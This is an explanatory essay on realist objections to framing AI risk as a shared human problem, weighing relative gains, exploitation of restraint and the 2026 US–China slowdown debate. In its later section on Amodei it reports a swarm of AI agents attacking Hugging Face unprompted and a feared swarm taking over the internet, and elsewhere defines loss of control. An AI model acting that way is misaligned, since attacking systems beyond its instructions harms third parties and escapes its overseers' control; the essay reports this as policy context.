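# Realist objections to framing AI risk as a shared human problem

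## What each side claims, and what realism is

Realism is a family of theories in international relations that explain what states do by their power and by the lack of any authority above them. People who reason this way object to a common framing of advanced AI, in which the technology endangers everyone and rival states should therefore restrain it together. The disagreement became a public quarrel in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development worldwide and continued limits on chip sales to China. President Donald Trump played down such calls and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*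 (2026). Before the essay came out, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had summed up the American position, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

### The shared-risk framing

The shared-risk framing presents AI's dangers as a threat to all people that rival states should address together. Its best-known early text is a single sentence from May 2023, in which scientists and company heads declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most honoured scientists, among the signatories, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement named no state and proposed no measure,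 so a government could have signed it and continued racing.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is more definite. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text for the Future of Life Institute, the think tank behind the statement. The signatories are politically mixed and include Steve Bannon; Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Jon Wolfsthal, a former official of the US National Security Council, wrote in support that human-level AI "presents a common challenge for all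 of humanity". The institute also released a poll in which 64 percent of Americans wanted superintelligence held back until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll covered only the United States, and the signatories did not say who would enforce the prohibition in other countries.

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, includes rivalry between states in its account of the problem. The signatories note that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and see "a real risk" that capabilities would then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They say industry, government and society may therefore need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. But they also say that every company and every country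 is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to set a pace for the whole field. They address their request only to the US government, asking it to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprinted the letter a day later with 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He stressed that the signatories want mechanisms prepared and are not calling for a slowdown now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, likewise described a request for tools to use "if it ever becomes necessary". Some signatories go further in their own comments, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that people must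 coordinate to slow down to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be needed, but wanted a plan in case it was.

This framing combines three claims, and someone can hold one without the others. The first is a claim of fact, that the harm would reach everyone, whoever built the system. Micah Carroll of OpenAI makes it when he fears that in an international race "no nation will win, and we will all lose together". The second is a claim about interests, that all states want to avoid this harm. Altman made it when he told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The third is a recommendation that states should act jointly.

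A government can agree that AI poses a shared danger without ranking that danger first or agreeing to act jointly against it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government puts the chance of losing control of AI at 1 percent and the chance of falling under a rival's power if it slows down at 20 percent. It can agree that loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against the intentions of the people who run them and that nobody can correct, would kill its own citizens along with everyone else's. It will still prefer to race because it ranks falling under a rival's power as the greater danger. A second government might rank loss of control first and still refuse to act jointly because it cannot tell whether the other side is keeping its word. Bessent came close to making these distinctions in November 2026, when he described a planned dialogue with China on the risks that both countries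 face. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned that "our interests will not always coincide".

The July letter is weakest at the second of its three claims. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, identified these as that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this automation would pose serious risks, and that building the option to "pace" is a good response. IFP found empirical support for the first, judged that the other two rest more on qualitative arguments, and called the word "pacing" vague. The first two claims are factual and the third is a recommendation, but none concerns what a government such as China's wants from AI or how it ranks the dangers. IFP's own proposals don't depend on knowing either, because IFP takes the danger seriously while still planning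 for a rival, combining joint guidelines with China and tighter controls on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy.

### What realists believe

Realists use "anarchy" to mean the absence of a government above states that could protect them or enforce their agreements. The term does not imply disorder. A firm can go to court when a partner breaks a contract, but a state whose treaty partner cheats can do little more than protest, retaliate or arm itself. Because a state cannot count on anyone else to protect it, it has to look after its own safety, which realists call self-help. Good relations offer limited reassurance, since a friendly government may fall while its weapons remain.

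Under these conditions a state has reason to care about relative gains, which is what it gains compared with a rival, as opposed to what it gains in itself. The political scientist Joseph Grieco wrote this as a formula in 1988:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own payoff from an agreement, W is its partner's payoff, and k measures how much the state minds a gap between them. U is the agreement's value to the state after accounting for that gap. Suppose a deal to share AI research gives the United States a payoff of 3 and China a payoff of 5. If k is zero, the deal is worth 3 to the United States, which signs. If k is 2, the deal is worth 3 − 2(5 − 3) = −1, and the United States turns down a deal that would have left it better off in absolute terms. The value of k is small between close allies and large between rivals who may one day fight.

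In the formula, if an AI catastrophe would harm both states equally, W − V is zero and k drops out, however bitter the rivalry. Concern for relative gains therefore gives no state a reason to accept a disaster that would fall equally on all. It does affect the terms on which states would avoid the disaster, namely who has to slow down, from what position, and who is ahead when the slowdown ends.

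John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950 for situations in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond. Both can end up worse off even if neither meant to attack. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most severe when attack has the advantage over defence and when states cannot tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. AI seems to meet the second condition. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software so that engineers can repair them will also find flaws in a rival's software, and the rival cannot easily tell whether the model's owners mean to use it for defence or attack.

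Realists agree on most of this but draw different conclusions from it. Classical realists, the best known of whom is Hans Morgenthau, trace the struggle between states to a human desire for power. They expect states to cooperate when prudent diplomats find that national interests overlap, and only for as long as the overlap lasts. Defensive realists, among whom scholars usually include Jervis and Kenneth Waltz, think that states mainly want security and that a state that grows too strong drives others to combine against it. They think arms control can work when it makes both sides safer and each can check that the other is complying.

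Offensive realists are more pessimistic. John Mearsheimer, their leading figure, holds that no state can be sure of another's intentions, so great powers take more power whenever they can bear the consequences. On this view, states do cooperate, but fear of cheating and concern for relative gains keep their cooperation shallow and brief. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, Mearsheimer (2026) calls competition between great powers "endemic" to the modern system of industrialised states.

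Realists do not share a single forecast for an agreement on AI. A defensive realist could favour a limit on AI development that both sides can verify, while an offensive realist would expect the same limit to break down. Both would be making a forecast, and it takes a further argument to get from the claim that states will compete to the claim that the United States should compete.

### "AGI realism"

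Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, supplied that further argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He called his position "AGI realism". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. His three tenets are that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that "we need to not screw it up". The last tenet shows that he accepts the danger. He wants democracies to build a comfortable lead (the time by which one country's best systems are ahead of a rival's) and to use part of it to work on safety and the rest to impose safety rules on everyone else.

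Aschenbrenner shares the academic realists' belief that power decides such matters, but little else. He proposes a programme for one country rather than a theory about all countries, as they do. His programme also depends on what kind of government wins. Waltz and Mearsheimer give little weight to a state's domestic institutions, so by their reasoning China has as much cause to fear an all-powerful democracy as an all-powerful dictatorship.

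Critics with a background in international relations argue that a consistent realist would doubt that American dominance could bring a stable order, because dominance provokes other states to balance against it. Even in the 1990s, at the height of its relative power, the United States could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. The critics add that if slightly weaker systems can do most of the harm that superintelligence can, no lead would be permanently decisive, and Washington might have to defend its AI rules by military threat for as long as it wanted them kept. Chinese commentators talk as balancing theory would predict. Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation, whom NDTV Profit also quotes, said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance".

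This criticism works well against a modest lead but less well against the kind Aschenbrenner has in mind, and realists disagree about dominance. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that American superiority was too great for other states to balance against, and was peaceful for that reason. Mearsheimer thinks global dominance is practically unattainable, but in his 2001 book he made an exception for a state with clear nuclear superiority. Aschenbrenner in effect proposes a second exception. Whether he is right depends on whether a state can turn a technical lead into decisive advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all others, before its rivals catch up or attack. No theory of international relations can settle that, because it is a question about what AI can do.

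### Three objections

The realist case against the shared-risk framing comes down to three objections, and none of them requires the danger to be imaginary.

The objection from divergent interests is that states do not all want the same thing. They fear different outcomes from AI, hope for different benefits and start from different positions, so a phrase like "everyone's interest" hides a bargain in which some will do better than others. A measure that one government presents as protection for humanity may look to another like a way to preserve the current ranking of states.

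Realists who raise the exploitation objection accept that both sides might prefer joint restraint but doubt that it would hold. Exploitation means using another state's restraint to gain on it, openly or by cheating in secret. No authority exists to punish a state that cheats, and if a few months of hidden work could yield a large lead, each state has a motive to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating.

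The objection from unilateral restraint is that appeals to humanity's common fate may produce limits at home and none abroad, even though everyone who made them wanted both. This could happen because such warnings have the most influence in countries where employees can sign open letters and voters can punish governments. Supporters of pacing take this worry seriously. The July letter acknowledges the pressure against slowing down alone, and IFP wants any measure to avoid "systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries".

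## The objection that states' interests in AI diverge

### Who speaks for everyone

E. H. Carr, a British historian and former diplomat, wrote the classic attack on appeals to a common interest in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). He criticized the belief in a "harmony of interests", which holds that the real interests of all nations coincide, so a government that disturbs the peace must have misunderstood its own. Carr noticed that this belief appealed most to countries that were already doing well. Nineteenth-century British writers recommended free trade to every nation when British factories had the most to sell. After 1918, British and French statesmen praised peace as the interest of all while defending a settlement they had largely written. Carr granted that almost everyone wanted peace, but some states wanted to keep the existing order and others wanted to change it. A contributor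 to Times Higher Education's *The Canon* (2009) credits Carr with explaining why the dissatisfied powers of 1918 saw so little harmony of interests with the victors.

Carr wrote that privileged groups invoke the doctrine "in perfect sincerity" and that it helps them "justify and maintain their dominant position", as quoted from his book in the SAASS Wiki, a collection of student notes. Showing that Altman or Amodei truly fears a catastrophe therefore does little to answer Carr. He would ask who would be ahead if every country did what they recommend.

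The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt was harsher. In *The Concept of the Political*, he adapted a phrase from the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, writing that "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat." In the rest of the passage, which AZ Quotes reproduces, he warns that a state claiming to fight for humanity puts its enemy outside humanity and may then feel free to use any means. A government could do the same with AI by claiming that a limit on it protects the species. It could then treat a country that goes on building as a menace to everyone rather than a competitor, which would make sabotage or air strikes against that country's data centres easier to justify.

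Schmitt's record is a reason for caution about his argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* notes his intellectual support for National Socialism and his active involvement with it, and a theory that treated universal principles as a fraud was useful to a regime that wanted no outside limits. Schmitt also wrote that humanity as such cannot wage war because it has no enemy, at least not on this planet. That exception matters for AI because people who fear loss of control think humanity may soon have such an enemy.

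Carr and Schmitt study what people say, but Mearsheimer reaches a similar conclusion with an argument that depends little on what anyone says or means. *The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer 1994) makes five assumptions: the international system is anarchic, states cannot be certain of each other's intentions, every state has some means of hurting others, states want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to survive. None of these alone makes a state aggressive, but together they give even a state that only wants to survive a reason to fear other states and to seek more power than they have.

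Some realists argue that ending cheating would not solve the problem of relative gains. If inspectors could see into every data centre in the world, nobody could break an AI treaty unnoticed. But the treaty might still leave one side stronger, and that side could later use its strength to threaten or attack the other. Better inspection could therefore help prevent cheating without answering the objection that states' interests diverge.

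In a new article on great-power competition, Mearsheimer (2026) sees the United States and China building rival "bounded orders", sets of institutions that each power leads for its own side. He also expects that China will not overtake the United States by 2076, partly because its population is shrinking and ageing. His forecast concerns power in general, and he did not mention AI in the article's abstract or when he introduced the article in *International Security @ 50*. But AI that could do the work of the missing workers would weaken his demographic argument. A Chinese government that accepted his forecast would therefore have a strong motive to refuse a freeze on AI, the technology most likely to prove it wrong.

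### Why a state might refuse a freeze that helps it

Under Grieco's formula, U = V − k(W − V), a government could reject a limit on AI even if it believed the limit would make it safer. Grieco presented the formula in an article, quoted in the blog post *Grieco* (2008), where he argued that anarchy makes states less willing to cooperate "even when they share common interests".

Take a proposal to freeze AI at present capabilities, again with invented numbers. Both the United States and China would face a smaller risk of disaster, and each values that at 10. Both would also give up progress. The United States expects that it would have advanced fast and puts its own loss at 6, while it puts China's loss at 2. Its payoff V is then 10 − 6 = 4, and China's payoff W is 10 − 2 = 8. If the United States minds the gap with a weight k of 2, the freeze is worth

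U = 4 − 2(8 − 4) = −4

and it refuses, although by its own estimate both countries would be better off. The formula also gives the point at which it would change its mind. When the rival gains more, a state accepts only if k is smaller than V/(W − V), which here is 4/4, or 1. Everything turns on how large k is, and two political scientists who answered Grieco in 1991 argued that it is often small.

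Duncan Snidal replied that the effect weakens as the number of states grows. A state with many rivals can protect itself by forming coalitions, and it falls behind all the others if it turns down deals that they accept. In a simplified version, which is not Snidal's own model, a state compares itself with the average of its rivals. In the earlier example of a research deal worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China, a k of 2 was enough to make the United States refuse. If there is also a third power that gets nothing from the deal, the United States falls 2 behind China but moves 3 ahead of the third power. Its average gap is then −0.5, so the deal is worth 3 − 2(−0.5) = 4 to the United States, and it signs.

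Snidal conceded that relative gains still matter when there are only two actors, or a few very unequal ones. The most advanced AI fits that description fairly well, since the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else. More players may not make a freeze easier, because outsiders who kept building would gain on both countries that had stopped, so each would want the outsiders bound too. Mearsheimer also objects to the mathematics. Snidal assumed that states share the gains from cooperation equally, in proportion to their size, which Mearsheimer thinks removes the gap the model was meant to study.

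Robert Powell argued in 1991 that k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, depends on whether force is a usable option. If military technology means that an attacker would suffer heavy losses, a rival cannot do much with a small advantage, and states can concentrate on their own gains. If an attacker would lose little, even a small gap is frightening. By this reasoning, two countries with large nuclear arsenals should be able to tolerate gaps in AI, because neither can attack the other without suffering unacceptable damage. Mearsheimer replied that Washington and Moscow had worried intensely about relative gains throughout the Cold War despite their nuclear weapons. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons for minding a gap.

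Evidence from trade supports Grieco's claim that states care about gaps, but not his explanation of why. Mearsheimer cites Michael Mastanduno's study of American policy towards Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television, which found that Washington worried about relative gains and not about cheating. Japan was an ally and had no prospect of attacking the United States. Powell had pointed out, about similar cases between the United States and Europe, that fear for survival could hardly explain such worries, and Mearsheimer agreed. A better explanation is that governments want their own firms to win. A government could therefore refuse a limit on AI for commercial reasons while describing its refusal as a matter of national survival.

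AI also makes the two motives harder to separate. Mearsheimer argues that military strength rests on economic strength, so no state can safely ignore relative gains in trade. The same AI models write commercial software and look for weaknesses in an enemy's networks, so even a deal confined to civilian AI would shift military power. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect AI to reshape the balance of power, and list deterrence and the projection of force among the things it will affect. If they are right, Powell's argument is no longer reassuring. A system that could find submarines or disable an enemy's command network would make force usable again between nuclear powers, which would raise k.

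### Who gains from a freeze

A country that leads and a country that follows will judge the same freeze differently, but which of them should favour it depends on where each expects to be without it, not just on their positions today. Suppose that the best American systems score 100 on some measure of capability and the best Chinese systems 90. If Washington expects the scores to reach 200 and 150 in three years, a freeze would leave it with a lead of 10 points instead of 50. If Beijing expects both countries to reach 200, the same freeze would keep China 10 points behind instead of letting it catch up. With these expectations, both governments would refuse, each believing that the freeze favours the other.

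If two governments each oppose an AI freeze because they expect to pull ahead, at least one of them must be too optimistic about its own progress, since a freeze that everyone obeys can't weaken each country relative to the other. If each instead feared that the other was about to pull ahead, both would want to sign. The objection is therefore strongest when both governments are confident, and it would lose much of its force if either came to doubt that it could win.

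American and Chinese interests also depend on what the freeze applies to. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a *Global Times* article on Chinese reactions to the slowdown debate, cites a Stanford University index that puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. It also quotes JPMorgan analysts, who think the United States leads in capability while China competes on cost, openness and distribution. A cap on capability would leave China close behind, with its cheap models still on the market. A cap that held each country's stock of advanced chips at its present level would preserve an American advantage in hardware. Diplomats could call either cap a freeze, but Washington would prefer the one on chips and Beijing the one on capability.

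States' interests in AI could still conflict even if engineers learned to control it completely. Engineers who work on control try to make a system do what its developer intends. If they succeed, the system no longer threatens everybody, but it serves the developer's government more reliably. Suppose that an American model could plan the defence of Taiwan and followed every instruction exactly. Its makers would regard it as safe, but China's leaders, who want to bring Taiwan under their rule, would find it more dangerous than a model that sometimes failed. American officials would likewise take no comfort from a Chinese system that obeyed the Communist Party perfectly.

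This is why Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, discuss the world order before AI. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American research institute, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist and founder of semiconductor companies. They hold that the two governments want to organise the world in incompatible ways and that AI is a means of doing so. They scorn the British disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker, who argued early in the atomic age that science had bound all nations into one society with common interests. They answer that no invention can erase such differences. This is a sound reply to Noel-Baker's claim about interests in general, but it does not address the narrower claim that two hostile governments might both want to avoid one particular disaster.

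### Beijing's reply and its American mirror image

During the slowdown debate of September 2026, Chinese officials and commentators made Carr's argument against American companies. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry took Amodei's essay, which asked for chip controls, as further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese observer of technology policy, argued that Amodei contradicted himself by accepting that pacing AI would eventually need China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

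Two days later the *Global Times* published a broader version. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told Qi that when it gets harder to stay ahead, "you want everyone else to slow down". He also predicted that no company would slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not bought them an overwhelming edge. Neither man seems to have asked whether the warnings were true, and Carr's kind of argument does not require them to. But a company may profit from a correct warning, as a smoke alarm maker does from correct statements about fires.

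One way to test whether the suspicion is justified is to ask what the proposers of each measure would lose from it. Export controls on chips hurt China and the American firms that sell chips, but they protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors, so Carr's argument fits them well. A slowdown that bound every leading company would also bind Anthropic and give up some of the lead that the chip controls are supposed to preserve. The Chinese criticism is weaker against a slowdown, unless one assumes, as Ma does, that the companies would break their word.

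The commerce ministry's inference from the essay to American policy is weaker still. Stan remarks that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal blog post as though it came from the White House. In the same week Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, rejected a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China. According to the experts in the *Global Times*, the companies' wish to slow down and the politicians' refusal to do so both serve to contain China. This theory is hard to test, because both an offer and its rejection count as evidence of the same plot. A Chinese reader could still fairly conclude that neither camp in Washington had offered Beijing terms it would want.

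China's officials use universal language too. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry's spokesman, responded to the slowdown call by saying that AI matters for the well-being of all humanity and asking all parties to develop it openly, "for good and for all". American hawks read this much as the Chinese commentators read Amodei. They focus on the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025 along with a plan for global governance and technology sharing. Dodge and Hochberg call it a "parallel-institution play", meant to rival the British and American institutes that test advanced models and to let Beijing set the rules in the name of cooperation. They argue that a country that is catching up gains from any arrangement that spreads technology and burdens the leader with regulation. They describe China's aim as "slowing everyone else down, while China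 tries to speed up".

Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of their article containing the passage on the Chinese organisation. Claude worked from a conversation with one of them, and they edited the text. The passage offers no inside knowledge of Chinese intentions, though Claude's role does not make it wrong. Like Ma, Dodge and Hochberg infer motive from who would benefit. Their historical warning is more concrete. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which countries would share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes. Some of the technology and trained staff later ended up in weapons programmes. A body for sharing AI could have a similar effect whatever its founders intended.

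The two readings together support Carr better than either does alone. An American company that depends on its lead in computing power asks for controls on chips in the name of safety, while the Chinese government, which is short of advanced chips, asks for open access in the name of humanity. Each proposal would relieve its author's main weakness. *AI's greatest risk* (2025), a commentary in the Inquirer by a scholar at Tsinghua University, argues that countries now compete over how AI risk is defined. On this account, Americans stress extinction and "frontier models", the most advanced systems, which makes Silicon Valley's companies indispensable to any solution. Europeans stress ethics, where they can extend their experience of regulating data. China describes AI safety as a global public good, so that no small group of nations may monopolise it.

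The scholar's description of the United States fits its AI companies better than its government. Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and Dodge and Hochberg quote him to make the same point. If warnings of catastrophe were simply an instrument of American power, the American government would probably use them more. The scholar also goes too far in treating AI risk as something that people construct. Governments can choose which danger to emphasise, but their choice doesn't determine whether a powerful system would escape human control.

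### The interest that remains

Carr, himself a realist, wrote in an extract from *The Twenty Years' Crisis* in The National Interest's *E.H. Carr* that realists do a service when they expose a sham, but that pure realism can offer only "a naked struggle for power". He thought sound political thinking needed both realism and some common aim, even though later realists would in turn expose that aim as a sham. If a proposal favours its author, that is therefore a reason to bargain over its terms, but only sometimes a reason to reject its purpose.

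Grieco's formula supports the same conclusion. In the freeze example, the United States refused because safety was worth 10 to each side and the gap between their payoffs was 4. If both governments came to believe that the danger was far greater, so that avoiding it was worth 100 to each, and nothing else changed, the payoffs would become 94 and 98. The gap would still be 4. With k at 2, the freeze would be worth 94 − 2(4) = 86 to the United States, and both governments would sign. The United States would refuse only if it cared about the gap more than ten times as much, with k above 23.5. This result requires that the disaster would strike both countries about equally and that both governments believe in it, and realists can reasonably dispute both conditions.

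Some Chinese scholars describe such a mixture of motives. In *Beyond the Thucydides Trap?*, Cai (2025) doubts that AI must push a rising power and an established one towards war, which is the trap of the title. Cai describes a "symbiotic competition" in which the two compete while depending on each other, but still advises China to strengthen its own technology and build lasting advantages. Mearsheimer also accepts that enemies make deals, citing the arms control agreements of the Cold War. He thinks they worked because they roughly matched the existing distribution of power and satisfied each side's concerns about cheating. Negotiators could try to meet the first condition for AI by leaving each country about where it stands, if the two could agree on where that is. To meet the second, each government would have to believe that the other had really stopped.

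## The objection that restraint would be exploited

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed to terms that roughly preserved their relative positions, each would have to act on the belief that the other was complying. Realists who raise the exploitation objection think the side that trusted the other more would lose.

### The steps of the argument

The argument has five steps:

1. One state slows its AI development, to set an example or because it has signed an agreement.
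2. Its rival carries on, either openly or while pretending to slow down.
3. If the rival is cheating in secret, the first state misses it or finds out too late to respond.
4. The rival makes a gain that is large and lasting, not one that the first state can soon win back.
5. The call for joint restraint has therefore worked in practice as unilateral restraint.

People who warn that restraint would be exploited often switch between unilateral restraint and a treaty without saying so. If the United States slowed down without an agreement, China could continue openly, and better inspection would make no difference. Under a treaty between the two, either country could cheat secretly, so inspection might determine whether the treaty held.

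The conclusion needs every step, so it is less likely than any one of them. If there is a 70 percent chance each that the rival carries on, that the first state then fails to respond in time, and that the resulting gain lasts, the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. Realists can reply that even a much smaller chance is too high when a country might lose its independence. Slowing down is worthwhile only if B, the benefit of slower and safer development, exceeds pL, the chance of exploitation multiplied by the loss it would cause. If p is 0.34 and L is 100 on some scale of harm, B must be above 34. Someone who favours restraint can try to make cheating harder, which lowers p, or argue that AI itself is very dangerous, which raises B.

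### Why open societies might pay more

Realists expect restraint to disadvantage open societies most, because their politicians answer to voters, while a closed state such as China can suppress warnings about AI at home and ignore those from abroad. Hanania, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, describes how American pressure for a slowdown built up in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI systems would not do what people intended, and his warning aired in interviews on Fox and CNN. Amodei's essay followed within days, and Hanania thought it would be surprising if no slowdown resulted. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that month, 55 percent of Americans supported slowing AI development, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Do Americans Think About AI Data Centers?*

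Openness also makes a country's promises easier to check. American employees leak information and newspapers publish it, so Beijing might learn of American cheating from the press. Washington would get much less help from leaks and press reports in China, so the same treaty would bind the two countries unequally. House Speaker Mike Johnson went further and called opposition to new data centres a "Chinese psyop", though the evidence that Attack of the Fanboy cites does not show that China is manipulating the opponents.

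Hanania asks why the Chinese state, which readily uses force against whatever it considers harmful, hasn't already slowed AI. But a government with that much power over its companies could stop them faster than Congress could pass a law, if its leaders became frightened enough. American openness had not produced national limits by the end of September either. Most of the public wanted slower development and several company heads had endorsed it, but the president and the Speaker refused.

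### A lead to spend on safety

Aschenbrenner gave the argument its best-known form in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Its abstract, reproduced in Bmann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*, opens by claiming that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". His main example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons some 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed a large Iraqi army with few losses of its own. He expects superintelligence to compress decades of research into a few years, so a lead of a year or two could matter as much as the coalition's did. He fears that with such a lead, China could build what a *Summary of Situational Awareness* calls "a stable totalitarian world regime".

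Aschenbrenner's safety plan also depends on this lead. If two countries are level, neither can risk stopping to test a dangerous system, because each expects the other to pull ahead. A country two years ahead can stop for six months, repair the system and still finish first. He calls this the ability to "cash in" part of the lead. He considers an early treaty fanciful because "breakout" would be too easy. Either side could abandon the limits and reach superintelligence before the other caught up. He would offer China a deal later, once it was clear that America would win.

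A government that believes a few months could decide the course of the century will hesitate to give up six months of its lead for testing, so the fear that justifies building the lead also discourages using it this way. Aschenbrenner's plan needs leaders who fear China enough to race, fear AI enough to stop, and know how far ahead they are.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the different criticism that describing AI as a contest for national survival helps cause one. This is plausible, since Chinese officials also read American essays, but it doesn't follow that China would hold back if Americans wrote differently.

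The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, opened the recommendations in its November 2024 annual report by urging Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission also called for multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the Pentagon's highest priority rating for AI supplies, which would put those orders ahead of others. The recommendation included nothing like Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the lead for safety work. The commission also assumed that China was in the same race. The original Manhattan Project began as a race against a German bomb programme that turned out to be far behind.

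Members of both parties made the same assumption. At a hearing described in Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, said China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI".

Companies gain from this argument too. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration and the next day ran a full-page advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* presents the race as a story that serves the people telling it. Carr's suspicion of interested parties therefore applies to advocates of both racing and slowing down.

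### Amodei's slowdown and its limit

For years, Amodei favored racing, at least against China. In *The Wall Street Journal*, Amodei (2025) urged the incoming Trump administration to establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* described the present task as deciding "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up".

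In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) keeps that position but also calls for a slowdown, because AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wants companies to spend longer making models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it, but not to stop training.

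Amodei's plan has three steps, and he commits Anthropic to taking only the first alone. That step is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, he wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, he wants democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

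Competition from China limits how much democracies can slow AI development. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) summarises the passage as a claim that American companies can slow only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects could move ahead if they slowed further. If the lead is eight months and American companies halve their speed while Chinese companies keep theirs, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after sixteen months. By then the American companies are eight months behind their original schedule, a delay equal to their initial lead. A sharper slowdown would use up the lead sooner, but the total delay would still be limited to eight months.

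The US lead looks too short for what Amodei wants. He writes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China only about six or seven months behind. Some of the missing time would have to come from an agreement with China or from a wider lead. To widen the lead, Amodei asks for tighter limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, action against smuggling and remote use of data centres, and better protection against the theft of models. Kumari reports that Amodei thinks these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years, but the danger Amodei describes may arrive within one year.

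ChinaTalk questions whether China would keep its speed if American companies slowed down. Chinese companies learn from American models, partly by training their own on the Americans' outputs, so they would lose some of that help. Holding finished models back for testing might set American companies back even less, because they could continue their research while their Chinese competitors waited for something new to copy. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had warned in August that a policy delaying American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership, but he doesn't account for what Chinese companies would lose from the same delay.

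Amodei concedes much of the realist case. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him agreeing with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He also accepts that a broad limit on AI development would create an enormous incentive to defect. But he rejects the conclusion that America cannot slow down at all, since a country with a lead can give up part of it and remain ahead. Aschenbrenner made the same point in 2024. The two differ mainly over when to start giving up some of the lead, and over whether a treaty is worth attempting before the race is won.

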